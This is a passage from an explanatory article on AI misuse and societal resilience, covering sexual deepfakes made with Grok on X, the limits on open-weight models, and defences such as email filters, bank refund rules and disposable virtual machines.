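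Most people on X did not ask for sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people), but this did not protect the women in the images that others requested. Honest users can undo some of a spammer's work by reporting a message before others see it, but they can't undo a deepfake by declining to make one themselves. If ten million benign people and 1,000 abusers join a service, there will be more victims, even though the share of abusers is tiny.

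Other users can limit how far an image spreads by reporting it or refusing to share it, but by then strangers, colleagues or classmates may have seen it, and the victim can't undo that.

Public anger helped later victims. After protests from users, journalists and governments, X limited Grok's image editing feature to paying customers, and then said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The benign majority's complaints mattered because one company could change the tool for everyone. No company can change an open-weight image model running on an abuser's computer, although the law can still punish the abuser.

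### Can society become resilient in time?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It offers a way to protect people from misuse that does not depend on keeping models from attackers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects the world will depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly.

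Narayanan and Kapoor explained part of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A marketer and a fraudster can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish them. An email filter has data on the sender and the number of recipients, so it is a better place to stop phishing. Such defences also work whichever model the attacker used, including one with open weights. The British rule that made banks refund fraud victims fits this approach because it gave banks a reason to stop fraudulent payments whether or not the fraudster used AI.

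Resilience takes time to build. Hospitals, banks and government agencies have to provide most of it, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves describe organisations as slow. A gang of five people can try a new model the day it comes out because it doesn't have to go through a procurement department. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as a short window for defenders to prepare, but many important changes take longer. For example, the screening rule for synthetic DNA that NIH-funded scientists buy does not start until July 2027.

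Some measures are much quicker. Segal says engineers can remove the risk of this kind of attack at no cost by running a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. A company can also rehearse revoking access so that it doesn't have to improvise after a theft. Neither measure requires a better AI model, so restricting models would not delay them, but each organisation has to adopt them for itself.
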